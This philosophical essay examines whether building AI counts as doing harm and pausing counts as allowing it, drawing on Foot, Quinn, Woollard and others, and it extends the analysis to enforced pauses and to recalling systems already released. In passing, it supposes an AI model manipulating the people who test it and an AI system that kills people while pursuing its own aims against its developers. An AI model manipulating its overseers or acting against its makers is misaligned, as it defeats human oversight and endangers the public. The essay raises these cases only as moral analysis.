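# Doing versus allowing harm in judgments about pausing AI, and the arguments against the distinction

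## Two opposite verdicts on pausing and building AI

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer under water does harm, because they are its source, while someone who watches a swimmer drown allows harm if they could have prevented it. Most people think the pushing is harder to justify than the watching, and that judgment matters in medical ethics, the ethics of war and the law. In recent years it has also shaped the debate over whether companies should keep building increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems or pause.

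Some people think that building advanced AI is blameworthy, because it could kill everyone, and that pausing wrongs nobody. Others think that pausing is blameworthy, because AI could save many people who will otherwise die, and that building it is blameless.

*Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of a leading AI textbook. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In this image, whoever builds AI pulls the trigger, and whoever declines to build it puts the revolver down. The image also suggests, though Russell did not say so, that nobody can complain about a decision not to build. Russell directed his rebuke at the governments, which he accused of a "dereliction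 of duty", although they are not holding the revolver. A person can evidently condemn building AI in these terms and still think that those who merely allow it are badly at fault.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues for the same verdict at length. He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who has two close relatives in the car, whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone on board. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly larger, and he has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be putting at risk, whereas the driver asks his passenger. Häggström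 thinks each of these differences strengthens the duty of restraint. The point about stakes is open to doubt, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses. A company that declines to build might deprive some people of a cure, which is a much greater loss than the five minutes the family would have saved by jumping.

Häggström would accept a risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, but he puts the present danger in double-digit percentages. He holds that developers must show the risk to be small before they release anything, and concludes that building without meaningful guarantees is "morally impermissible". He says the companies should stop. Defenders of this verdict can compare the people who might have benefited from AI to patients who miss out on a cure. We ordinarily think that patients have a case against a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not against a researcher who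 retired a year before she would have found their treatment.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reaches the opposite verdict. He writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will mean more deaths. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also calls the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should be held back until it is clearly safe, "deeply immoral".

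Andreessen gives no argument for the word "murder" in his manifesto, which consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe". He lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralize society, so he never weighs the lives AI might save against the lives it might end. He could mean that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Or he could mean that someone who stops others from building a life-saving technology kills the people it would have saved, as someone might kill by taking away a safety net. The phrase "prevented from existing" suggests the second reading. But he condemns "any deceleration", which would include a company that chooses to slow its own work without stopping anyone else.

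Many positions lie between these two verdicts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees merit in both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that building it too fast "is reckless", and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison in favour of one with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

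### What a pause could mean

The word "pause" covers policies that differ in who stops the work, on what authority and for how long. A voluntary pause is a developer's own decision to stop or delay building more capable AI. Anthropic took a small one in 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

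An enforced pause is a halt or delay that a government or treaty imposes on developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two American proposals. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development by a company whose actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Häggström wants American regulation first and binding international agreements shortly afterwards, because a single country can bind only the developers within its reach.

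Proposals for the length of an AI pause range from months to forever. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sorts the positions from a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. None of them defended the simple six-month pause that a famous open letter had requested that year. Chips would keep improving during it, so companies might make one sudden leap when it ended, and rivals who ignored it would catch up. Some participants preferred to wait until just before AI became dangerous, then use whatever lead the most careful developers had for safety research, which a single leading company could do alone. Others wanted a halt until a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration was in place. A total stop might gain a few decades, but it would require ever tighter control over computing as chips and training methods improved. Still others opposed any pause, and one participant,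 Matthew Barnett, warned that temporary bans tend to become permanent.

Duration matters morally because the harm critics attribute to a pause grows with its length. A six-week pause might delay a treatment by about six weeks, whereas an indefinite ban withholds it from everyone who would ever have needed it.

What a pause stops also matters. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing the release of new models, as with drug testing, while their development continues at full speed. That would delay many of the benefits without removing all of the danger, because, as Häggström points out, a company has to run a model internally to test it, and a sufficiently manipulative model could manipulate the testers.

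The two sides accuse each other of different kinds of harm. Critics of building AI fear that developers will create a system that causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for people who never agreed to the risk. Critics of pausing fear that people who are already ill or ageing will die of diseases that existed before anyone thought of building AI, and they object that pausing means withholding the remedy.

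### The pause debate in late 2026

By the end of 2026, few people with power over AI development were asking for a full pause. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, and it notes that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September Amodei did call for an immediate slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, WLRN reported, while President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside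 evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which also quotes safety experts who think the plan is too weak and Casar's renewed demand for a ban. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites figures according to which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

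Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rightly complains that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would welcome a pause that included every relevant party. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason to oppose a pause only if the pause leaves rivals free to continue. If a pause bound everyone, Amodei would have to rely on his confidence in safe building and on the forgone benefits, an objection Andreessen makes in stronger language.

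Amodei also rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, Russell's revolver misleads by suggesting that the odds are fixed. But developers would not necessarily be less responsible, because a risk that a company can reduce by taking care is, if anything, more clearly that company's doing.

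### The asymmetry and two ways to attack it

The case against building rests on the asymmetry, the general principle that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, other things equal. "Other things equal" means that the size of the harm, the motive, the foresight and how much one would have to give up to avoid the harm are the same. Suppose a man unplugs his neighbour's freezer out of spite, and another man, equally spiteful, notices that his neighbour's plug has worked loose and leaves it. The food spoils in both houses. Someone who accepts the asymmetry thinks the man who pulled the plug acted worse.

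According to the equivalence thesis, the asymmetry is false, and doing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things equal. Its supporters would say that a nurse who withholds an antidote because she wants her patient dead is no better than one who gives poison for the same reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person the source of a harm, but this disagreement mainly affects harder cases than these.

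The asymmetry implies that building AI needs a stronger justification than pausing does, even where the numbers of deaths at stake are similar. The argument is that if an AI system kills people, its developer is the source of their deaths, or at least of the risk, whereas a developer who declines to build has at most allowed people to die of cancer.

This does not show that a pause wrongs nobody. The asymmetry only compares doing harm with allowing it, and allowing harm can still be seriously wrong, as when a bystander could throw a drowning swimmer a rope without any sacrifice and does not. Anyone who thinks a pause wrongs nobody must also hold that developers do not owe the sick this kind of rescue, or that the danger of building AI excuses them from it.

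Whether Andreessen's charge depends on the asymmetry is less clear. He may mean that letting people die is as bad as killing them. This is the equivalence thesis, and it would require him to weigh deaths from AI against deaths from its absence, so he could not dismiss the risk of extinction. Or he may mean that those who block AI kill the people it would have saved. In that case he needs the asymmetry as much as his opponents do, because the word "murder" has its force from the sense that killing is worse than failing to save. The dispute is then over which of the two policies counts as killing.

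A critic can try to show that the asymmetry is false, or can leave its truth open and argue that our reasons for believing it are unreliable. Critics who take the second approach use a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief loses support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. For example, if a woman reads ten past three on a station clock and then learns that the clock stopped last week, she no longer has any reason to think it is ten past three, even though it may be.

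These strategies appear in three challenges to the distinction. Defenders of the equivalence thesis argue that the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight of its own, often by comparing pairs of cases that differ only in that respect. Psychologists have measured an omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, and some of them consider it an error that discredits the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Critics of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are, use the reversal test, in which they ask people who oppose changing something in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other and, if not, why the current level is best.

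The arguments for equivalence are meant to show that the asymmetry is false, and the experiments are meant to undermine our grounds for believing it. The reversal test is a less direct challenge. Leaving things as they are usually looks like doing nothing, so an attachment to the status quo can be mistaken for a principle about harm. In the AI case, it is not obvious which option preserves the status quo, since a pause keeps today's models in place and continued building keeps today's pace of development.

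If the equivalence thesis is true, nobody may appeal to the asymmetry to condemn either building AI or banning it. The asymmetry could still be true if a debunking argument succeeds, but it would need other support. A defender would naturally look for that support in an account of what doing harm is and why people should have a stronger claim not to be harmed by others than to be saved.

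## What makes a harm done rather than allowed

A man who holds a swimmer under water is clearly the source of the harm. It is less clear whether a company is the source when it releases an AI system that kills people years later, and rivals were ready to release something similar. Philosophers have tried to define the difference between doing and allowing harm more exactly since Philippa Foot reopened the question in 1967. Each of their accounts sorts the easy cases correctly but has trouble with at least one strange case, and AI development often resembles the strange cases more than the easy ones.

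### Intending, making certain and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates the distinction from several others that people confuse with it, including one about intention. A driver who hits a pedestrian without noticing her has killed her, although he did not intend to. A man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. An AI company that never meant to hurt anyone may deserve less blame for a disaster, but its lack of intent does not show that it merely allowed the disaster.

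Whether someone does harm or allows it also doesn't depend on whether the harm was certain. Suppose a woman puts small amounts of poison in a man's meals, with a 20% chance that he will survive. If he dies, she has killed him. If only one person can water a plant and doesn't, that person guarantees its death but only allows it. So if a developer estimated a 10% risk of catastrophe and the catastrophe happened, it could not use the low probability to argue that it had merely allowed the deaths. If the catastrophe never happens, the developer has killed nobody, and any complaint against it must be about the risk.

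The distinction also does not depend on whether a person moves their body. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and he seems to do this harm rather than allow it. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a benefactor phones her attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child, yet she seems only to let the child die. Philosophers dispute both cases, but if Foot and Bennett are right, a company that pauses AI development does not do harm merely because its directors vote and send out instructions.

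Finally, doing harm is not always wrong. People who kill in self-defence do harm, often permissibly. Allowing harm can also be seriously wrong, as when parents fail to feed their children. Classifying building AI as doing harm is therefore not enough to show that building it is wrong.

On most current theories of causation, people can cause harm by allowing it as well as by doing it. If my houseplants die because I failed to water them, for example, my failure is a cause of their death. To distinguish doing harm from allowing it, we therefore need to know how the two kinds of cause differ.

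### What would have happened anyway

One way to tell whether someone did a harm is to ask what would have happened without them. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the asymmetry, considers a simple version of this test, on which an agent did the harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. It works for the swimmers. The man held under water would have lived if his attacker had never existed, but the man a bystander left to drown would have drowned anyway.

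Kagan also gives a counterexample to the test. When a king dies, his elder son takes the throne, and the younger wastes his inheritance. The younger son comes to the palace hungry, the new king sends him away with nothing, and he starves. Without an elder brother, he would have been king and had plenty to eat. The test therefore implies that the new king killed his brother, when he obviously only let him starve.

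A company that declines to build AI could be in the new king's position. Imagine that it employs most of the best researchers in some branch of medicine, and that it decides not to build a system that would have found a cure. Had the company never existed, those researchers would have worked for a rival and found the cure there. The test implies that the company killed the patients, which is no more plausible than saying the same of the king. (If it hired the researchers to keep them idle, its conduct would be closer to a barrier case.)

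We could instead ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. The brother would still have starved if the king had been away, so this test correctly implies that the king merely allowed the death. Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives a counterexample. An SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The prisoner would have died without Franz, so the test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is clearly false. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not make what Franz did any less wrong. In a note, she rejects the reply that the prisoner would have died a different death because Hans would have killed him instead of Franz. She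 says this reply assumes that Franz killed the prisoner, which the test was supposed to establish.

Franz's case is relevant to the AI debate because developers can say that if they do not build a dangerous system, someone else will. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will get there first is a respectable version of this argument. But the argument fails to show that the builder only allows harm, for the same reason that Franz's defence would fail. If a company's system kills people, the company has killed them, even if a rival was a month behind with an equally lethal system.

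The thought makes more sense as a justification for doing harm. Suppose Franz had taken the job because he expected to kill fewer prisoners than Hans would. He would still have killed people, but he could say something in his defence that the original Franz cannot. A developer who expects to build more safely than its rivals is in a similar position. It has to argue that it may impose a risk to prevent a larger one, and if the asymmetry is true, imposing a risk is harder to justify than allowing someone else to impose one. It also has to show that the rival would have gone ahead anyway, and that the developer's own progress is not what keeps the rival competing.

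In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard attributes the problem to these tests' shared assumption that a person who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. That assumption is false when a second cause would have produced the harm anyway.

Some philosophers have tried to save the tests by changing the alternative we imagine. Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had abstained from intervening, perhaps by being asleep. Howard-Snyder replies with a man who wakes to see a rock rolling towards him. He could jump aside, but the rock would then kill some children further down the hill, so he tenses his muscles and lets it hit him. If he had stayed asleep, his body would still have stopped the rock. Donagan's test therefore implies that he merely allowed the rock to stop, which seems unfair to him. Kagan considers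 asking instead what would have happened if the agent had not behaved in that particular way. But the drowning swimmer would have lived if the bystander had behaved differently, so this test counts the bystander as doing harm too and no longer separates doing harm from allowing it.

Even if one of the tests had worked, it would not have shown that allowing harm is innocent. Bennett calls it a muddle to excuse a bystander on the grounds that the death would also have happened if he had never existed. A nonexistent person bears no responsibility because he could not have prevented the death, but the bystander could have. Likewise, a company that declines to build a cure cannot clear itself simply because the patients would have died if it had never been founded.

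### Foot's sequences

Foot asked how a person is related to the sequence of events that led to a harm, such as the sequence a coroner identifies as the cause of a death, rather than what would have happened otherwise. People do harm when they start a harmful sequence, as an arsonist does, or when they sustain one that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they choose not to stop a sequence they could have stopped. Foot also counted "enabling", which is removing an obstacle that was holding a sequence back, as a way of allowing harm. This is the most disputed part of her account, and it matters mainly for enforced pauses.

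On Foot's account, Franz does harm because he initiated the torture and Hans never began. In the same way, a company that builds a lethal AI system does harm because it initiates the sequence that ends in people's deaths, whatever its rivals were planning. A company would also do harm if it took over someone else's dangerous system and kept it running when the system would otherwise have shut down for lack of money, because it would be sustaining such a sequence. A company that declines to build a cure allows harm, because it does not stop a sequence that began in the patient's cells.

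The best counterexample comes from Warren Quinn, another defender of the asymmetry. A helpful man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out, and the neighbour dies. He allowed her to die, but it seems odd to say that a harmful sequence was already threatening her while the furnace was burning and he was at home.

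Many of the people whom a pause might harm are like the neighbour in the furnace case. Someone who will develop a fatal tumour in 2045 may be healthy now, or not yet born. If allowing harm requires a threat that already exists, a company that declines to build AI today does not allow that person's death, but it would be strange to conclude that the company kills her. Samuel Rickless replies to the furnace case that a threat existed all along, in the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold, and one could say something similar about ageing and disease.

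Woollard thinks the distinction depends on whether the sequence leading to the harm is "appropriately independent" of what you do, not on when it starts. If you drive past a trapped man whom a boulder is going to crush, you allow his death whether the boulder is already rolling or will start rolling in several hours. Her view seems right, and Foot's account classifies building and declining sensibly, but Foot does not explain what sort of independence she needs. It cannot be causal independence, because the man would have lived if you had stopped to free him.

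### Quinn's actions and inactions

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) holds that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other.

Woollard illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. He passes a third man, Charlie, who is in the path of a boulder. If he stops, his passengers will die. He keeps driving and the boulder crushes Charlie. His driving contributes to Charlie's death, but only because it explains why he did not stop and help. His most direct contribution is therefore an inaction. If the boulder had been blocking the road and he had pushed it onto Charlie to get through, his most direct contribution would have been the push.

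A company that declines to build a medical AI system may spend the year making software for accountants instead. This work contributes to a patient's death only by explaining why nobody at the company was looking for the cure, so on Quinn's account the company allows the death. A company that trains and releases a lethal system contributes to deaths through what it does, and not merely because its actions explain something it failed to do.

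Bennett objects that Quinn never says what an action is. Quinn offers no principle that rules out describing pushing the boulder as a failure to leave it where it was, even though that description is silly. Woollard suggests borrowing a principle from the tests that failed earlier and applying it to the conduct instead of the harm. If Franz had never existed, it would not be true that Franz tortured anyone, so the torture is an action. If the new king had never existed, it would still be true that he did not feed his brother, so his refusal counts as an inaction. On this suggestion, it does not matter that Hans was waiting, or that the brother would have inherited the throne.

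One of Quinn's amendments concerns a train passenger on his way to rescue some drowning people. He sees someone tied to the track ahead and could stop the train, but he lets it run so that he can reach the water in time. Although the passenger has not moved, Quinn thinks he kills the person on the track. Quinn counts the train's motion as the passenger's own action because the passenger wants it to take him to the water. If he had failed to stop the train for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have allowed the death.

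This bears on AI systems that run on their own for long periods. Suppose a company's system is managing a chemical plant, and the staff learn that it is about to vent something poisonous over a town. They could switch it off, but they leave it on because they want the day's production. Although no one at the company does anything, Quinn would say that the system acts for the staff and that they kill the people in the town, even if a previous owner started it.

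This result is awkward because two passengers could sit equally still on the same train, and one would kill while the other allowed a death, because they wanted different things. Intention was supposed to be a separate matter. A defender of Quinn can answer that the passenger need only want the train to continue, not the person on the track to die, so Quinn is not confusing doing harm with intending it. But the amendment could then count some companies that decline to build as doing harm. A drug maker might shelve a cure because it wants a disease to keep spreading and its treatments to keep selling. If the train counts as the passenger's agent, it is not obvious why the disease does not count as the company's. A developer that pauses out of caution has no such wish, and would be glad if the disease stopped on its own.

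### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, returned to Foot's sequences and tried to explain what makes someone's conduct part of one. A snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to hospital. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it crushes Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob does not put his car in the way because he would then reach the hospital too late. Bob's push is part of the sequence that kills Victor, whereas the absence of his car from the boulder's path is just a background condition, like the absence of a wall.

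Woollard calls a fact "substantial" if it is fit to be part of a sequence. Positive facts (that something is the case) are substantial, but negative facts (that something is not the case) usually are not. An agent does harm if a substantial fact about his behaviour is relevant to the harm, and not only through a non-substantial fact. If the only connection between his behaviour and the harm runs through a non-substantial fact, he merely allows the harm.

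The last condition explains how someone can allow harm by acting. Suppose that Bob's car is parked in the boulder's path and he drives it away to get to hospital. Driving is a positive fact about him, but it leads to Victor's death only because it leaves no car in the way, so Bob allows the death. Woollard thinks that Bob would do harm by driving the car away if it belonged to Victor. She counts the absence of a victim's own protection as substantial relative to the harm to him, because it is more than a background condition.

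An unbroken series of facts connects the company that builds to the deaths. It trained and released the system, the system attacked people, and they died. The company that declines to build is connected to its patients' deaths only through the absence of something it might have made with its own money and staff. This is still true if it cancels a project halfway through, just as it is true of Bob when he drives away his own car.

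In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Woollard added that a negative fact is substantial if it is contrary to our normal presuppositions. We expect actors to appear, so the actor who stays at home does harm. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, thinks that this makes the distinction depend too much on what people are used to. Suppose a woman who is tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her car, and a thief steals the car and dies in a crash. We do not expect cars to lack brakes, so on Woollard's account she does harm. But if removing brake cables became a common response to theft, a missing cable would no longer surprise anyone, and the account would seem to imply that she merely allows the thief's death.

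Similarly, an AI company might release a system without a shutdown control that everyone expects it to have. If every company stopped fitting such controls, their absence would no longer be surprising. But an industry surely cannot turn harms it does into harms it allows by lowering its standards together. This problem is less serious for AI than it looks, because releasing the system is a positive fact whatever the industry's habits are. It would matter more if the only complaint were that the company left something out. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

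Blair also thinks that the case of Franz and Hans is a problem for Woollard. Woollard accepts that a killer's victim might have died anyway, but she expects some fact along the way to depend on what the killer did. She answers that even if a device would have fired the gun at exactly the same instant had the killer not fired it, a closer look will always find a fact that depends on him, such as the pressure of his finger on the trigger. Blair thinks that one can always imagine a more elaborate device. This dispute probably doesn't matter for AI, since no rival is going to release the same system at the same moment through the same servers.

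### Systems that act for themselves

Foot, Quinn and Woollard agree that a company does harm when a system it built kills people, and that a company that simply declines to build a system allows any deaths the system would have prevented. Their agreement is reassuring because they reach it by different arguments. But they agree less fully than this suggests, because a dangerous AI system might behave much more like a person than like a boulder.

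We do not usually say that someone has done harm if the harm came about wholly through another person's independent will. Woollard says little about this condition, but she discusses two examples in a note. A poisoner whose innocent servant carries the poisoned food to the table still does harm, because the harm comes about through the servant's action but not his will. Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although an executioner swung the axe. He did it because Elizabeth had ordered it, so his will was not independent enough to make the killing his alone.

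If a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to design a weapon, his will is independent of the company's, and it is natural to say that he did the harm and the company at most made it easier. An AI system that itself decided to kill people would be disobeying its developer, unlike the executioner, who was obeying Elizabeth. One might infer that the more wilful the system is, the less its developer has done. Developers would then have the best claim to have merely allowed the deaths in the scenario that most frightens critics of AI, where a system pursues its own aims against its makers' wishes.

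I don't think a developer merely allows the harm its AI system does just because the system acts on its own will, although the accounts do not settle the matter. The developer built the system and gave it its desires, and may have had good reason to expect what it would do. If a man breeds a vicious dog and opens the gate, the dog's independence does little to excuse him. The developer's position also differs from that of parents, who help form their children's wills but are not murderers if their children commit murder. Parents do not choose their children's desires by a process that they know often goes wrong, and they do not own their adult children.

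Woollard's discussion of guns supports the same conclusion. In most guns, pulling the trigger removes a catch that holds back a spring, so firing a gun looks like removing one's own barrier, and hence like allowing harm. She answers that the catch is part of the threat, because without it the spring would not be under pressure. When a person's own resources are part of what threatens somebody, setting them off counts as doing harm. A company's AI system fits this description well, at least while the company owns and runs it.

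### Why the difference might matter

A clear account of the distinction may not explain why it matters. Foot argued that it matters because doing harm violates negative rights, which are rights against interference, while allowing harm violates at most positive rights, which are rights to goods or services. Negative rights are generally harder to override, but a critic of the asymmetry will ask why they should be.

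I think Quinn gives the strongest argument. If morality were neutral between killing and letting die, someone trapped on a road would be safe from us only if he stood to lose more by dying than other people stood to gain. His own refusal would never make any difference. But a thing is morally mine only if my say over what happens to it can sometimes override the greater needs of others. Quinn concludes that the man's body would not be his, and would seem "to belong to the human community".

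The argument is about having a say, so it does not forbid harm to people who agree to it. A surgeon may offer a dangerous operation to a patient who wants it, but may not force it on another patient. This argument supports Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the world's eight billion people better than any estimate of the odds does. A woman dying of cancer might reasonably want to gamble on rapid AI development, but she would also be gambling with the lives of her neighbours, who are not covered by her consent.

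Howard-Snyder finds a gap in Quinn's argument. Even if my body is mine only when some of my wishes about it take priority over other people's needs, those need not be my wishes not to be harmed. We could rank children's rights above adults' rights, or rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. These rules would be absurd, but they would also give some people a say that others' needs could not override. Quinn argues that giving positive rights priority over negative ones would be incoherent. That does not rule out dividing rights in some other way, so he has not shown what is special about rights against harm.

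Woollard tries to fill the gap with the idea of imposition. If I run you over, my behaviour intrudes on your body, which she calls causal imposition. If morality requires me to crash my car into a tree to save you from some other danger, your need intrudes on my body and my car, which she calls normative imposition. Woollard argues that anything that belongs to a person must have some protection against both. A car is not mine if other people may dismantle it whenever they need the parts, or if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive to work.

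The asymmetry provides both protections. It makes doing harm to what is yours hard to justify, and it often permits me to allow harm to you when preventing it would use up what is mine. A rule about the upper half of the body would provide neither. Woollard also considers a substitute for ownership that is neutral between doing and allowing, so that others would have to protect my body as well as refrain from damaging it. My authority would then extend to everyone else's body, since they would have to use theirs for my benefit, and I would have to use mine for theirs. You do not violate my authority over my body if you let me get soaked in the rain while you hold a spare umbrella.

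I think this repair succeeds against Howard-Snyder, because it explains why the line should fall between doing and allowing rather than somewhere else. Woollard admits that it depends on our bodies belonging to us. Anyone willing to deny that can reject the repair, though few people are.

Woollard's account supports the objection to building AI that kills people more strongly than it supports the permission not to build AI. An AI system that kills people clearly imposes on their bodies. A duty to build AI would impose on developers, but much of what it would take is money and computers, and Woollard holds that we have less authority over external things than over our bodies. A duty to keep working would also put researchers' bodies and minds at others' use. However, a company with ample funds and a nearly finished cure would have less to complain about if it had to finish the cure than a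 woman would if she had to give up a kidney.

The permission to allow harm also has limits. My car still belongs to me even if I am required to use it to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital, and it is seriously damaged as a result. According to Blair, Woollard's book goes further and requires large one-off sacrifices in emergencies, perhaps even a broken arm, and regular smaller contributions to people in continuing need. Woollard's defence of the asymmetry therefore makes a voluntary pause easier to justify than a dangerous release, but those who pause still have some obligation to the sick.

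### Developers who have already released a system

A company that discovers that a system it has already released is dangerous faces a different choice from one deciding whether to build. Philosophers discuss such choices as cases of "letting oneself do harm". In the standard case, Poisoner, a woman puts lethal poison in a teapot in the morning. A man drinks from it at the same time every afternoon, and she can still warn him. If she keeps quiet, she fails to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, but her silence itself does not kill him.

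The case comes from *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Hanna 2015). *Letting Climate Change* (Unruh 2021) sets out two variations. In the first, the woman has time either to warn the man or to save two strangers from drowning. Most of us think she should warn him, although she would normally have to save the larger number. Letting herself do harm is evidently worse than merely allowing harm. In the second, two people will drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over a stranger who is trapped on the road. It seems she must not drive over him. But if letting herself do harm were as bad as doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, and she should kill the one. So letting herself do harm cannot be as bad as doing it.

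Unruh argues that a company can be in the woman's position even though its staff change, if its conduct makes a difference to the outcome and it can be identified over time as the same agent. Her example is a city council that bought cheap switchboards for its railway years ago and now declines to replace them. Similarly, when an AI company appoints a new chief executive, that does not end its responsibility for an old model.

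A developer that learns its released system is dangerous should therefore deal with it before turning to greater dangers it is not responsible for, at least when the numbers of people at risk are not too different. If its engineers could either disable their own system or help a rival fix a somewhat more dangerous one, they should start with their own. But if disabling their system meant cutting the power to a hospital and patients would die as a result, they may not do it merely because more people would die otherwise.

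Ingmar Persson, who raised the problem in 2013, thinks this concern for one's own record has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". He asks why I should care more about people I will have killed if they die than about others who will die just as painfully. Unruh replies that the woman has already wronged the man by exposing him to the poison, and that we owe something special to those we have wronged. Such an obligation can outweigh the needs of strangers without permitting us to kill. This seems to me a good answer because it focuses on the victim rather than the poisoner's record.

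The obligation does not depend on blame. If someone had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the woman would still have to hurry back as soon as she found out. So a developer that took every reasonable precaution before release can still have duties afterwards. Nor does the woman have to be sure that she poisoned the tea. Unruh thinks she may leave five poisoned strangers and go to pour it away even if she is only 75% certain, though Unruh concedes that such a strong priority is difficult to justify. A developer will usually be less certain than that, and the priority is harder to justify when the evidence is weaker.

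Unruh extends the idea to wrongs that people can foresee committing. Someone who tends to drive home drunk ought to book a cab before the party, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a company that expects to cut corners when a competitor gets ahead has reason to bind itself now not to. It also has reason to be wary of publishing a model in a form that anyone can copy, because it would lose the chance to put things right.

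A voluntary pause does not meet these obligations if a company stops training its next system but leaves a dangerous one in service. The company also has to withdraw or repair the old system, and withdrawal may hurt users who have come to depend on it, including some whom it was keeping alive. Quinn's and Woollard's accounts disagree again about whether the company does this harm or allows it. Quinn's seems to make switching off a working system an action, and so a way of doing harm, unless he can supply the "special amendments" that he mentions for withdrawals of aid but never explains. Woollard would say that the company allows the harm because the system is its own, though she thinks that people who have come to rely on such help may be owed proper notice before it ends.

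## Whether an enforced pause does harm or allows it

A company that stops its own research withholds something of its own, and on the accounts of Foot, Quinn and Woollard it merely allows the deaths its systems might have prevented. A government that bans AI development goes further by passing a law, sending inspectors into data centres, and fining or jailing people who carry on. Yet if a cancer drug arrives ten years late because of the ban, the patients who die in the meantime die of a disease the government did not cause. The government only stopped other people from developing the drug sooner.

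An enforced pause is a barrier case, in which someone removes or blocks what would have saved a victim. Philosophers who think doing harm is worse than allowing it disagree about how to classify barrier cases, because some look like killing and others like letting die.

### Four barrier cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects four of them. In Burning Building, a man jumps from the top of a tower. A firefighter puts a free-standing net beneath him and leaves to do other work, and then the man's enemy pulls the net away. In Gallows, an innocent man is standing on a trap door with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. The enemy and the hangman clearly kill their victims, although neither touches them.

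In Impoverished Village, a woman has given her accountant full control of her money. She learns that because of a misunderstanding he is about to sign away a tenth of her income to save lives in a remote village, and she phones to stop him. In Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. She disconnects the first patient, who dies, and saves the five. The woman and the doctor each do something that leads to death, but they seem only to let people die.

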